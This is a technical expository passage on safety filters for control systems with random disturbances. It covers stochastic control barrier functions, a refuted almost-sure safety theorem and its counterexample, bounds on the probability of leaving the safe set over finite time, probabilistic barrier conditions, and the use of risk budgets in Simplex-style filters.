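dx = (f(x) + g(x)u) dt + σ(x) dW,

and the barrier function h then follows dh = a dt + b dW. The drift a is the average rate of change of h, and b is the size of the noise in h. By Itô's formula, the chain rule for such equations,

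a = ∇h·(f + gu) + ½ tr(σᵀ ∇²h σ), b = ∇h·σ.

The second term of a appears because random motion changes the average of a curved function.

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, proposed a condition that looks like the ordinary barrier inequality with α(h) = h:

a ≥ −h wherever h > 0.

According to the third theorem of the paper, published in *Automatica* in 2021, a system whose command always satisfies this condition stays in C for all time with probability one.

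*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) points out that the theorem contradicts a result in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021). According to that result, a condition of this type supports only a lower bound on safety that decays with time. Clark later co-wrote a short paper refuting the theorem, *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023).

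The counterexample is Brownian motion with no control, dx = dW. With h(x) = x, the safe set is x ≥ 0. The drift of h is zero, and 0 ≥ −x for every x > 0, so the condition is satisfied. The theorem then implies that Brownian motion never becomes negative, which is false.

Suppose the motion starts at x = 1. If a path reaches 0 before time T, then by symmetry it is equally likely to be above or below 0 at time T. The chance of reaching 0 by time T is therefore twice the chance of being below 0 at time T, or 2Φ(−1/√T).

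| Time T | Chance of having reached 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 |

Once at 0, the path becomes negative immediately. The theorem puts every entry in the right-hand column at zero.

### The gap in the induction

Clark's proof picks a low threshold θ and compares h with an auxiliary process U that starts at θ. While h is below θ, U receives the same random increments as h and a drift of −θ. While h is above θ, U stays constant. The argument then has three steps:

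1. During any one interval below θ, the drift of h is at least −h, which is at least −θ. So if h starts the interval at or above U, it stays at or above U.
2. By induction over the successive intervals, h ≥ U at all times.
3. U falls by at most θt on average up to time t, so a standard inequality limits the chance that U ever drops below −ε to θt/ε. A small enough θ makes this as small as desired.

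The second step fails because an induction over intervals proves something about all times only if the intervals together cover all times, and So and colleagues show that these don't. When a Brownian path first reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any period immediately afterwards, however short, so all the later crossing times in Clark's sequence coincide with the first. The induction therefore covers only the time until h first falls to θ, before the danger begins.

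In a coin-tossing walk with steps of size ε, each crossing is a separate event that adds an error of about ε to the comparison between h and U. The number of crossings per unit of time grows like 1/ε, so the total error doesn't vanish as the steps shrink. Its limit is called local time, which measures how much time a path spends near a level. In the Brownian counterexample, U equals the smaller of h and θ, plus half the local time at θ, minus θ times the time spent below θ. Because θ is tiny, the local time term soon exceeds the last term, and U rises above h.

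Several other results depended on the theorem. In Clark's paper, it supports the guarantees for constraints that the command affects only indirectly, such as the distance to a wall, and one of the guarantees for noisy sensors. So and colleagues list five later papers that used it. One of them, *Non-smooth Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Vahs and Tumova, 2023), deals with safe sets that have corners, such as the free space around several obstacles. It uses a reciprocal barrier, a different type for which the guarantee can be repaired, but its proof repeats the faulty induction. The proof also counts the path's crossings between smooth regions one at a time, and this part still needs a new argument because a noisy path crosses those borders infinitely often too. A later paper, *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*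 (2025), cites the refutation.

### Reciprocal barriers

A reciprocal barrier function B grows to infinity as the state approaches the edge of the safe set. The simplest choice is B = 1/h. Clark's paper also claimed almost-sure safety for barriers of this type if the drift of B is at most α₃(h), where α₃ is a strictly increasing function with α₃(0) = 0. Clark's proof has the same gap here, and So and colleagues could neither close it nor find a counterexample, but they proved the theorem with a different argument that uses Tanaka's formula, which accounts for local time.

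Nishimura and Hoshino use a weaker condition, that the drift of B is at most γB for some constant γ > 0, and here the reason for safety is easy to see. The average of B can grow no faster than e^(γt). The chance that B exceeds a level K at some time before t is then at most B(0)e^(γt)/K. To reach the boundary, B would have to exceed every K, so the probability of reaching it is zero. (They also require h to be such that the state cannot escape to infinity.)

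Itô's formula turns both conditions into conditions on h. The drift of 1/h is −a/h² + b²/h³. The second term is positive because 1/h curves upwards, so noise in h raises 1/h on average.

| Source | Condition on the drift of h | Safe with probability one? |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | a ≥ −h | No |
| So and colleagues | a ≥ b²/h − h²α₃(h) | Yes |
| Nishimura and Hoshino | a ≥ b²/h − γh | Yes |

The false theorem lacked the term b²/h. If b stays away from zero, this term grows without limit near the boundary, and the drift must grow with it. Brownian motion, which can reach zero from a positive start, fails both of the valid conditions near x = 0. If the noise fades at the boundary, the drift doesn't need to be large. For example, dx = x dW never reaches zero from a positive start. Nishimura and Hoshino's condition covers this case with γ = 1, but the corrected condition of So and colleagues doesn't.

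Wang, Meng and colleagues illustrate the cost with the system dx = (x + u) dt + σ dW and the requirement x < 1, so h = 1 − x. Without noise, their reciprocal barrier allows any command up to h³ − x. With noise the limit is h³ − x − σ²/h. (They print the last term as 2σ²/h, but Itô's formula gives σ²/h.) For σ = 0.1 the limits are:

| Distance h from the boundary | Largest u without noise | Largest u with noise |
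|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −1.99 |
| 0.001 | −1.00 | −11.0 |
| 0.0001 | −1.00 | −101 |

### How fast the push has to grow

A push that grows to infinity isn't automatically enough. So and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the ratio of the drift to the squared noise. Suppose that

a/b² = γh^(−p),

with γ > 0. If p < 1 and the noise does not fade away, h reaches zero with positive probability, even though the drift becomes infinite there. If p > 1, it never reaches zero. In the borderline case p = 1, it never reaches zero if γ is at least ½, and otherwise it can. The ratio must therefore grow at least like 1/(2h).

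With b = 1 and a drift of 1/√h, for instance, a system that starts at h = 1 still reaches the boundary with probability about 0.09. A drift of 1/h reduces the probability to zero.

The distance of a Brownian motion from the origin provides a check on the threshold. In n dimensions this distance has a drift of (n − 1)/2 divided by the distance itself, and a noise of size 1, so γ = (n − 1)/2. In one dimension γ is 0, and the motion keeps returning to the origin. In two dimensions γ is exactly ½, and the motion comes arbitrarily close to the origin without ever hitting it. In three dimensions it wanders off for good. (The lemma as printed also says that h keeps some positive distance from zero whenever it never reaches zero. The two-dimensional case contradicts this, and the paper's own appendix supports it only for p = 1 and γ > ½.)

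The barrier 1/h leads to a drift of about b²/h, which is twice what is necessary. Using h^(−q) with a small q reduces this to nearly b²/(2h), but no barrier avoids the division by h.

In *Set Invariance with Probability One for Controlled Diffusion*, Wang, Teter and colleagues (2025) derive the same growth rate by a different method. They take the uncontrolled random motion, keep only the paths that never leave the set, and calculate the drift of those paths. For Brownian motion between 0 and π, the drift is cot x, which behaves like 1/x near 0. Nishimura and Hoshino's barrier method gives the same formula for an interval. By the drift-to-noise result, a push of 2 cot x also keeps the motion in the interval, but Wang, Teter and colleagues' test for a working controller would not find it. The test therefore does not find every controller that works, and failing it does not prove the task impossible,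 although they claim both.

All of these guarantees assume a controller that can react instantly and with unlimited force. At x = 0.01, the command cot x is about 100. A computer that updates every 0.1 seconds would hold that command until the next update and move the state by about 10, far beyond the opposite end at π. With updates at fixed intervals and Gaussian noise, the discrete-time argument applies again, and no barrier function can prevent the state from eventually leaving a bounded set.

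### What limited actuators can't do

Real actuators have limits, so near the boundary the drift of h cannot exceed some number A. Suppose the noise is non-degenerate there, meaning that its component across the boundary never falls below some β > 0. Then the ratio of drift to squared noise is at most A/β², while permanent safety needs it to grow like 1/(2h) as h approaches 0. The system therefore reaches the boundary with positive probability, whatever the filter does. If the safe set is also bounded and the noise acts throughout it, the chance of leaving within one unit of time is at least some p > 0 from every state, so the system eventually leaves with probability one.

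The braking vehicle shows what happens to a barrier function that was valid without noise. Let gusts act on its speed, so that dv = u dt + σ dW, with |u| ≤ 1. For h = 2d − v², Itô's formula gives

dh = (−2v(1 + u) − σ²) dt − 2vσ dW.

Under full braking, h stays constant without noise, but with noise it fluctuates and drifts downwards at the rate σ². A vehicle near the boundary of the old safe set may therefore well leave it, though it can still avoid a crash if a gust slows it down.

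If the same vehicle has to stay between two walls a distance L apart, it will eventually hit one of them. Over one unit of time, its engine and brakes can shift its position by at most ½ in either direction, while the gusts add a normally distributed shift with standard deviation σ/√3. The vehicle can avoid the walls only if that random shift falls in a window of length L + 1. Whatever the vehicle's position and speed, the probability of this is below one by at least a fixed amount, so the survival probability shrinks geometrically. This conclusion depends on the gusts never stopping. If they act only while the vehicle is moving, it can brake to a halt and stay safe from then on.

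Wang, Teter and colleagues cite a known equivalence with the worst-case theory. For systems with smooth noise coefficients, a set is invariant with probability one exactly when it is invariant for a related deterministic system in which an opponent can choose any disturbance, however large. The opponent can always choose one stronger than the vehicle's brakes, so no safe set remains, even though such disturbances are rare in the random system.

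An unbounded safe set is a partial exception. If a controller never stops pushing the state away from the boundary at rate M against noise of size c, the probability of ever reaching the boundary from a distance h is e^(−2Mh/c²). In an example with M = 1 and c = 0.1, Nishimura and Hoshino give 0.862 as a lower bound on the probability of permanent safety for states more than about 0.01 from the boundary. In their simulation, however, the primary command pulls the state back towards the boundary, and the filter pushes at full strength only within 0.01 of it. Their proof covers a single visit to this strip, but the state keeps returning, so it eventually leaves the safe set with probability one, after about 40 time units on average from their starting point.

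More recent papers often define safety without requiring it to be permanent. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), for example, defines safety over a finite number of steps and with a prescribed probability.

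## Bounding the chance of leaving the safe set in a finite time

A vehicle that will certainly leave its lane some day may still have an excellent chance of getting through the next hour. The K-step exit probability measures this chance. If the safe set consists of the states with h(x) ≥ 0, it is

P_exit(K, x₀) = P( h(x_k) < 0 for some k ≤ K ),

where x₀ is the state at the start. A path counts as a failure if the state is outside the safe set at any of the first K updates. (Excursions between updates don't count.) A low risk at each step taken separately says little about this number. If the chance of being outside is 0.01 at every step, the exit probability over 100 steps could be anything from 0.01 to 1, depending on whether the same few paths fail again and again or a different path fails each time.

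Calculating the exact chance of leaving the safe set within K steps would require accounting for every possible sequence of disturbances. The practical alternative is a condition that the filter can check one step at a time and that bounds this chance over all K steps.

### From an average to a probability

The oldest condition of this kind restricts the average. Suppose that h never exceeds some maximum M and that the filter always picks a command with

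E[h(x_{k+1}) | x_k] ≥ α h(x_k), for some α between 0 and 1.

This condition is the discrete-time barrier inequality with an average on the left, so h may lose at most a fraction 1 − α of its value per step on average. In 2023 Cosner and colleagues used it to bound the probability of leaving the safe set, building on Harold Kushner's 1960s work on stochastic stability.

The proof uses a supermartingale, which is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never more than its present value. A gambler's fortune in a fair or losing game is an example. Ville's inequality applies to a supermartingale W that can't become negative, like the fortune of a gambler who can't borrow:

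P( W ever exceeds λ ) ≤ W₀/λ.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops once her fortune passes λ. Her average fortune is still at most W₀. If she passed λ with probability above W₀/λ, those cases alone would contribute more than W₀ to the average, and the other cases could not lower it because her fortune is never negative.

A safe system has a high h, while Ville's inequality limits how high something can rise, so the proof turns h upside down and rescales it:

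W_k = M/α^K − h(x_k)/α^k.

1. W_k is non-negative up to step K, because h ≤ M and 1/α^k ≤ 1/α^K.
2. W_k is a supermartingale, because the condition on the average makes h(x_k)/α^k rise or stay level on average.
3. If h(x_k) is negative at any step up to K, then W_k exceeds M/α^K at that step.
4. Ville's inequality with λ = M/α^K therefore gives P_exit ≤ 1 − α^K h(x₀)/M. ∎

For h(x₀)/M = 0.9, α = 0.99 and K = 100, the bound on the probability of leaving the safe set is 1 − 0.9 × 0.366, or about 0.67. At ten updates a second, 100 steps cover ten seconds. After a minute (K = 600), the bound is 0.998, which is so close to 1 that it is of little use.

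The general theorem allows a constant offset on the right of the condition, which is zero here, and it also covers small violations. The chance that h ever falls below −γ is at most

1 − ((h(x₀) + γ)/(M + γ)) · ((αM + γ)/(M + γ))^K.

With γ = M/2, the bound falls from 0.67 to 0.52. This is a counterpart, for random disturbances, of input-to-state safety, where a larger set stays invariant under a bounded disturbance.

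No better bound follows from the same premises, even though this one gives 0.1 at K = 0, when the system is certainly safe. Consider a system that at every step either jumps to the safest possible value, M, or falls just outside the safe set, with the probability of the jump chosen to meet the condition exactly. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, so it attains the bound. Real vehicles don't behave like this, but a better bound needs a premise that excludes such jumps.

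### The cost of planning with the mean disturbance

Many filters don't compute the average of h. They compute the average next state and evaluate h there, which is simpler and needs no model of the noise beyond its mean. By Jensen's inequality, this overestimates safety whenever h is concave (curved downwards), because then

E[h(x)] ≤ h(E[x]).

For h = 1 − x² the difference is exactly the variance of x. For other concave functions, Cosner and colleagues bound it by (λ/2) tr(cov(w)), where λ is the largest curvature of h and the trace is the sum of the variances of the components of the disturbance w. The same effect made h drift downwards at the rate σ² for the braking vehicle in gusts. If h is linear in the state, like the distance to a wall, the difference is zero.

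A robot in a corridor 1 metre wide can use h = 0.25 − y², where y is its distance from the centre line in metres. If each step adds a sideways disturbance with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, the average of h after the step is 0.0009 lower than h at the average position. This difference is small in the middle of the corridor, where h is 0.25, but not near the wall. At h = 0.01, a filter with α = 0.99 that plans with the mean disturbance can accept a command that reduces h to 0.009 on average, a loss of 10% instead of the intended 1%.

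Subtracting the difference from the left side of the inequality corrects this and makes the filter steer the robot a little further from the wall. A designer can instead leave the filter unchanged and accept a weaker guarantee. For a robot that starts in the middle of this corridor, the theorem's bound on the chance of leaving the safe set within 20 steps is 0.25 with the unchanged filter, compared with 0.18 with the corrected one.

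### Small steps and small variance

Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, exclude the all-or-nothing jumps with two extra premises: in one step, h can fall below its predicted average by at most s, and its variance is at most σ². They then replace Ville's inequality with Freedman's, which gives

P_exit ≤ (V/(λ + V))^(λ + V) · e^λ,

with λ = α^K h(x₀)/s and V = (σ²/s²)(1 − α^(2K))/(1 − α²).

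Here λ is the remaining safety margin in units of the largest possible step, and V is the accumulated variance in the same units. Freedman's proof also ends with a non-negative supermartingale, but builds it from an exponential of the process, using the exponent that gives the lowest bound. The exponential weights large deviations much more heavily than small ones, so the bound falls quickly as the margin grows.

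For the case above, with M = 1 and s set to three standard deviations, the two bounds are:

| Standard deviation of h per step | Ville | Freedman |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.67 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.0004 |
| 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The Ville column is constant because that bound doesn't use the variance. For large noise it is the better of the two.

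Freedman's inequality also does not require the measure of safety to have a maximum M, which helps because natural measures, such as the distance to an obstacle, often have none. The 2024 paper applies the inequality to a two-legged robot walking around a round obstacle in 5,000 simulated runs, a case where the Ville bound is not available.

The paper's simplest simulation shows how much a worst-case analysis can overstate the danger. The system is x_{k+1} = 0.99x_k + w, where w has mean zero, never exceeds 1 in size and has a variance of at most 1/3. Starting from 0, x can reach about −63 in 100 steps if w is −1 at every step. Under random disturbances, Freedman's inequality limits the chance of x passing −30 in that time to about 0.03. This bound is still very cautious, as the standard deviation of x after 100 steps is at most about 3.8.

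Gaussian noise violates the first premise because no s is large enough. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) handle this by treating s as a cut-off and adding K times the chance that a single step exceeds it. For Gaussian disturbances, under smoothness conditions on h and the plant, the extra term is at most K e^(−s²/(2σ²)). In the row of the table with σ = 0.01, the best cut-off is about five standard deviations, and the total is about 0.002 instead of 0.0004. Heavier tails need a larger cut-off, which weakens the first part of the bound. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) derives an exponential bound for filters that work from an estimated state, and adds a sum of tail terms for the estimation error.

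A third way to improve on the linear bound is to change the function used in Ville's inequality. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* allows any non-negative function that decreases in h. With e^(−ah), for example, the filter keeps the average of e^(−ah) from rising by more than β per step, and the exit probability is at most e^(−a h(x₀)) + βK. For a = 10 and h(x₀) = 0.9, the first term is about 0.0001. However, the filter has to calculate the average of an exponential, which has a closed form for Gaussian noise but not for noise of unknown shape.

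### A limit on the risk at every step

A filter can also restrict the probability directly. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres and colleagues call h a δ-probabilistic control barrier function if at every safe state some command achieves

P( h(x_{k+1}) ≥ α h(x_k) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the state is safe now, it is safe at the next update with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever happened before. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives a chance of at least (1 − δ)^K of staying safe for K steps. To keep the total risk below ε, the designer needs

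δ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/K),

which for small ε is about ε/K. The proof is simpler than the supermartingale argument, and the result doesn't depend on where in the safe set the system starts. (Like Hobbs and colleagues' definition of a robust control barrier function, this one ignores actuator limits.)

The condition requires Δ = h(x_{k+1}) − αh(x_k) to be non-negative with probability 1 − δ. Checking this exactly requires the full distribution of the disturbance. Mestres and colleagues offer four substitutes that need less information about it.

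| Route | What the designer must know | What the filter enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | The mean of Δ and an upper limit b on Δ | Mean of Δ at least (1 − δ)b |
| Cantelli | The mean and variance of Δ | Mean of Δ at least √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations |
| Hoeffding | Samples of the disturbance, and limits on Δ and its random parts | Sample average of Δ at least (1 − δ)b plus a margin for sampling error |
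| Scenario | Samples only, if Δ is concave in the command | Δ ≥ 0 for every sampled disturbance |

The Markov method is the crudest. With δ = 0.01, the average outcome must reach 99% of the best possible one, which leaves almost no room for randomness. The Cantelli method replaces the upper limit with the variance and is usually less restrictive, though its constraint can be difficult to optimise. The Hoeffding method is the Markov method with an average estimated from data, and it also requires the command and the disturbance to enter Δ in separable terms.

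The scenario approach requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs more samples as δ shrinks. Drawing (2/δ)(ln(1/β) + m) samples is sufficient, where m is the number of free variables in the command and β is the chance that the samples drawn are too unrepresentative for the bound to hold. For δ = 0.1, β = 0.01 and m = 1, this comes to 113 samples.

### Two probabilities in one guarantee

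The parameter β accounts for the randomness of the dataset. A designer who happens to record an unusually calm hour will set the margin too low and cannot detect the error from those records. The last two routes therefore give a "double probability" guarantee: with probability at least 1 − β over the choice of dataset, the resulting filter is safe with probability at least 1 − δ per step over future disturbances. For K steps, the confidence drops to 1 − Kβ if an unrepresentative dataset could make the guarantee fail separately at each step.

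Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, show how ignoring the second probability affects a filter. Their simulated car follows another whose acceleration is random, and the filter uses 10,000 recorded accelerations to estimate how hard the car in front may brake. The filter is meant to keep the car safe over ten steps with a probability of at least 0.8, at a confidence of 0.85, so the braking estimate may be too low in at most 2.2% of steps.

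The obvious method is to sort the recorded accelerations and take the 2.2% point. This is right on average over all possible datasets, but any single dataset is about as likely to give too small a value as too large a one. In 10,000 trials, each with a new dataset, only 52.23% met the target. Lee and colleagues' corrected version takes a point further into the tail. This raised the average braking estimate from 1.56 to 2.10 m/s², and 99.97% of trials met the target. A worst-case filter would have had to assume 8 m/s².

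However, the comparison with the worst case overstates the method's advantage. The guarantee covers only ten steps of 0.01 seconds each, or a tenth of a second. The simulation also draws a new, independent acceleration at every step, so the draws largely cancel out. Over a ten-second run, the speed of the car in front varies with a standard deviation of only about 0.2 m/s. A real driver can brake at 8 m/s² for two seconds, or 200 steps in a row, which practically never happens under this model. Lee and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't directly cover accelerations that depend on earlier ones or whose distribution changes.

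### Bounds and observed failures

In experiments, filters of this kind usually fail far less often than their bounds allow. The 2023 paper by Cosner and colleagues simulates an inverted pendulum that has to stay within 30 degrees of upright. Every 0.01 seconds, noise disturbs its angle (with a standard deviation of 0.005 radians) and its angular velocity (0.025 radians per second). If the pendulum starts upright, the theorem bounds the probability that it leaves the safe range within one second at about 0.31. The simulations, with 500 runs from each of many starting states, produced failure rates below the bounds, which the paper calls conservative.

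The same paper tests a unit mass in a square with sides of length 1. A random force with a standard deviation of 1 along each axis acts on the mass at each 0.05-second step, while the primary controller pushes it towards the right wall with a force of 50. Over 500 runs, a filter that accounts for the noise produced fewer and smaller violations than one that plans with the mean disturbance. The bound was again well above the observed failure rate.

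Its third test uses a detailed simulation of a four-legged Unitree A1 robot on a path 7 metres long and 1 metre wide. The team estimated the disturbance from 15 minutes of simulated walking and ran each of three controllers 50 times. The controller without a filter had the largest violations, and the one whose filter corrects for Jensen's inequality had the smallest and fewest.

Later papers took up the corridor as a test case. Mestres and colleagues simulated 400 runs of 20 steps for each of their four routes with δ = 0.1. The guarantee allows a failure rate of up to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88, and the observed rates were far lower. They also recorded the noise level σ at which each filter could no longer find any admissible command: 0.03 for Markov, 0.13 for Hoeffding, 0.16 for Cantelli and 0.21 for the scenario route. (The Markov figure is suspicious. In the middle of the corridor, its condition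 should hold up to a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the test may have treated σ as a variance.)

The team then built a 3-metre course with a sideways slope and slippery plates for a real Unitree GO2 robot. The robot consistently slid out of the safe set without a filter or with one that assumed no disturbance. With the Hoeffding filter, which used data from 5,000 steps on the same course, it stayed inside in four out of five runs. This shows that modelling the disturbance helps, but five runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.5% to 72%.

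Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions*, provide the most informative comparison. They simulate a robot in the same corridor for 20 steps, with Gaussian noise of a known standard deviation of 3 centimetres and a primary controller designed to steer toward the wall. They set a total allowed risk for each filter and counted exits from the safe set over 5,000 runs.

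| Filter | Allowed 0.2 | Allowed 0.1 | Allowed 0.01 | Allowed 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of h, with Ville's inequality | 0.0036 | 0.0002 | no solution | no solution |
| Average of e^(−ah), with a = 35 | 0.0602 | 0.0276 | 0.0014 | 0 |
| Exact noise quantile at each wall | 0.0766 | 0.0374 | 0.0046 | 0.0002 |

An entry of 0.0002 means one exit. The first filter wastes nearly all of its allowance and then stops working, because even in the middle of the corridor the noise reduces the average of h from 0.25 to 0.2491. So α can't be higher than 0.9964, and the bound for 20 steps can't be lower than 0.07, even though a robot that steered back to the middle at every step would leave the corridor with a probability below 10⁻⁶⁰.

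The third filter, Teuwen and colleagues' own, describes each wall with a straight line and calculates the noise quantile exactly. It still uses less than half of its allowed risk, mainly because it splits that risk equally between two walls and the robot only ever approaches one. The robot also spends its first few steps far from any wall.

When the distribution is unknown, the methods need data, and the amount rises steeply as the allowed risk falls. In a comparison where every method had a solution, Teuwen and colleagues used 2,580 samples at an allowed risk of 0.5 and 108,430 at 0.1. With the larger dataset, their filter took 1.3 milliseconds per command and had an exit rate of 0.038. The scenario filter had no exits but took 390 milliseconds, and a filter based on sample quantiles of the curved function h took about half an hour. The Teuwen filter also stayed within an allowed risk of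 0.1 under two heavier-tailed distributions, although it was not given the distribution in either case.

### One chance in a billion

All of these experiments allow a failure rate between one in a thousand and nine in ten. Suppose instead that the requirement is a total risk of 10⁻⁹ over one hour, with ten updates a second. Then K = 36,000, and each step may fail with a probability of at most

δ = 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(1/36,000) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴.

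The Cantelli bound now requires a margin of √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations, or about six million. If gusts move a vehicle sideways with a standard deviation of one millimetre between updates, the vehicle would have to stay 6 kilometres from the edge of its lane. If the designer assumes Gaussian noise, the margin is 7.5 standard deviations, or 7.5 millimetres.

Cantelli's inequality, which gives the larger figure, cannot be tightened using only the mean and variance. For any mean and variance, some distribution attains the bound exactly, with a tiny chance of one enormous gust. The difference between 6 kilometres and 7.5 millimetres therefore comes entirely from what the designer assumes about the tail, the part of the distribution that describes very rare, very large disturbances. The next table gives the margin in standard deviations under four assumptions, two of which are the heavy-tailed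 distributions from Teuwen and colleagues' tests.

| Assumption about the noise | δ = 0.01 | δ = 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| Student's t with 8 degrees of freedom | 2.5 | 95 |
| Laplace | 2.8 | 22 |
| Only the mean and variance are known | 9.9 | 6,000,000 |

At a risk of 1% per step, the three named distributions require nearly the same margin, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. At the smaller risk, the required margins differ by a factor of more than ten, and the last two distributions switch order.

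We can't determine from data which distribution to use. An hour of records contains 36,000 disturbances. If the noise is Gaussian, the largest will be about 4 standard deviations, and the distribution from there to 7.5 has to be extrapolated. If the noise is Laplace or Student's t, the largest will be about 7, so we could use the records to rule out Gaussian noise but could hardly distinguish between the other two, whose margins differ by a factor of four. A separate source of large gusts that acts once in a million updates would probably not appear in the records, even though it is 36 million times more frequent than the permitted failures.

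A method that assumes nothing about the tail of the disturbance distribution needs samples from it. Teuwen and colleagues' formula requires more than ln(1/γ)/δ samples for a filter with a single constraint to reach a confidence of 1 − γ. For 99% confidence, this is 1.7 × 10¹⁴ disturbances, which would take about half a million years to record at ten per second, and the weather's statistics would have to stay the same throughout.

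Physical knowledge can replace some of the missing data. If an engineer can show that no gust in the operating area exceeds ten standard deviations, a worst-case filter in this example needs a margin of 10 millimetres. That is only a third more than the Gaussian assumption requires, and the guarantee no longer depends on the shape of the tail of the gust distribution.

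## The safe set and the switching rule when outcomes are random

An engineer can use a bound on the exit probability to judge a finished filter. The filter also needs a set of acceptable states, because it has to accept or reject a command at every update. With random disturbances, there is usually no set that the system never leaves, so the filter has to use a set defined with a time limit and a probability.

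### States that are safe enough for long enough

Let V_T(x) be the highest probability, over all control laws, that a system starting at x violates no safety requirement in the next T steps. The replacement for the safe set is

S(T, ε) = {x : V_T(x) ≥ 1 − ε}.

When outcomes are random, the safe set consists of the states from which some control law keeps the system safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Lesser calls this a stochastic viable set in *Stochastic Reachability for Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

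Dynamic programming computes V by working backwards from the end. Let I(x) be 1 if x is in the constraint set and 0 otherwise. Then

V₀(x) = I(x), V_{k+1}(x) = I(x) · max_u E[V_k(F(x, u, w))].

With no steps left, safety depends only on the present state. With k + 1 steps left, the best command is the one that leads to states from which the system has, on average, the highest chance of staying safe for the other k steps.

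Suppose that the vehicle approaching the wall is on ice, and that its distance d and speed v are whole numbers. At each update the brakes reduce the speed by 1 with probability 0.9 and fail to grip with probability 0.1. The vehicle then advances by its new speed, and it crashes if d falls below 0. At v = 1 and d = 0 it has to stop at once, so its chance is 0.9. At v = 1 and d = 1 it can afford one slip, and its chance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Continuing in this way gives the chance of avoiding the wall altogether:

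| Distance d | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.891 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.99999 | 0.989 |
| 5 | 0.999999 | 0.998 |

For ε = 0.01, a vehicle at v = 1 needs a distance of 1, and a vehicle at v = 2 needs a distance of 5. For ε = 0.2, distances of 0 and 1 are enough.

The set also depends on T. At v = 1 and d = 1, the vehicle is certain to survive one more step, but not two. The effect of T can be large when the noise never stops. The lane-keeping vehicle has a risk of about 0.00006 per update from any position. With ε = 0.01, S(T, ε) is the whole lane for T up to 158 updates, or about 16 seconds, and is empty for any larger T.

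The set also need not be invariant, even under the best possible control. On the ice, the state v = 1, d = 1 belongs to the set for ε = 0.01. Braking is the best the vehicle can do there, but with probability 0.1 it slips to d = 0, where its chance of staying safe is only 0.9, so it leaves the set. Averaged over both outcomes, its chance is still 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, but after the step it is either 1 or 0.9.

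V is hard to compute for systems with many state variables, because a table with 100 values per variable has a million entries for three variables and a trillion for six. Lesser used dynamic programming for a three-variable model of an anaesthetic in the body, in which the anaesthetist may add doses at random. For a six-variable spacecraft rendezvous, Lesser's team replaced the table with an approximation based on sampled disturbances.

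### The repeated gamble

The obvious way to adapt the Simplex filter is to accept a command if it leaves at least a 99% chance of staying safe under the best control from then on:

E[V(x_{k+1})] ≥ 0.99.

Otherwise the filter applies the backup, which here is full braking.

Let the vehicle on the ice stand two units from the wall, and suppose that accelerating and reversing always work. The primary controller commands acceleration, which would take the vehicle to v = 1 and d = 1. The chance from there is 0.99, so the filter accepts. At the next update it rejects everything except braking, and the vehicle stops in time with probability 0.99. The primary controller then reverses to the starting point and does it again. Every approach passes the test, but after 100 approaches the vehicle has hit the wall with probability

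1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

In a system where a single command can carry the whole 1% risk, this takes only 100 steps.

The Simplex proof fails at its inductive step, because the test now establishes only that the chance of survival is 99%. If the vehicle survives, its chance of having survived so far returns to 100%, and the filter has no record of the risk already taken.

The probabilistic barrier condition in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* also permits a new risk at every step, but its guarantee accounts for this by multiplying the survival probabilities. A designer who wants a total risk of 5% over 100 approaches could allow 0.05% for each. The vehicle would then have to be at least 3 units from the wall, instead of 1, when it reaches v = 1. Any allowance that it doesn't use on one approach can't be carried over to later ones.

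### Keeping a risk budget

A stricter repair is to require that the success probability never falls on average:

E[V(x_{k+1})] ≥ V(x_k).

The average of V at the end of the mission is then at least V(x₀), so the failure probability is at most 1 − V(x₀). But V(x_k) is the maximum over all commands, so only the safest commands satisfy the inequality. The same holds with a time limit, where V on the left covers one step fewer. On the ice, a vehicle at rest has V = 1 and any movement towards the wall lowers it, so this filter never lets the vehicle approach the wall.

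To allow some risk without allowing it repeatedly, the filter has to remember how much is left. It can keep a risk budget q, which starts at ε, and treat each command as follows:

1. It assigns a new budget q′ to every state that the command might lead to.
2. Each q′ must be at least 1 − V of that state, the lowest failure probability achievable from there. For a crash this is 1.
3. The average of q′, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, must not exceed q.
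4. If no such assignment exists, the filter applies the safest command, for which one always exists.

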